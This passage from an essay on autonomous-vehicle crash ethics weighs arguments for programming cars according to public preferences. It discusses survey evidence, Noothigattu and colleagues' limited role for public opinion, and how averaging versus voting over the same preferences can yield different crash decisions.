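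There is also a practical argument for following public preferences. The Swedish preferences conflict with the German ethics commission's rejection of age as a criterion, and Habla and colleagues expect people to be slower to adopt cars that act against their preferences. Slower adoption could lead to more deaths, whoever is right about the ethics, but the evidence that adoption would slow is thin. Habla and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they would buy or ride in such a car, and in the Korean choice experiment, whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. A car also cannot satisfy a public that is evenly divided. With five passengers against one pedestrian, either decision would go against the wishes of about half the Swedish respondents.

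Noothigattu and colleagues give public opinion a limited role. Their system would apply only when no technical solution or legal rule settled what the car should do. They also want to add moral principles over time, with the public's choice as a fallback. This answers much of the worry about prejudice, since a law could exclude features such as ethnicity whatever the majority wanted. Lawmakers would then be responsible for deciding how much to leave to the public.

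The engineers, or the people whose preferences they use, also have to choose how to combine those preferences. Suppose five people set the penalty for swerving at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 lives, and the car can save four passengers by swerving and killing one pedestrian. If the car uses the average penalty, it stays in its lane, because the average is 4 lives and swerving saves a net three. If the five people vote, it swerves, because three of them set no penalty. Both rules use the same five people's preferences, and their answers about crashes don't show which rule they would want.
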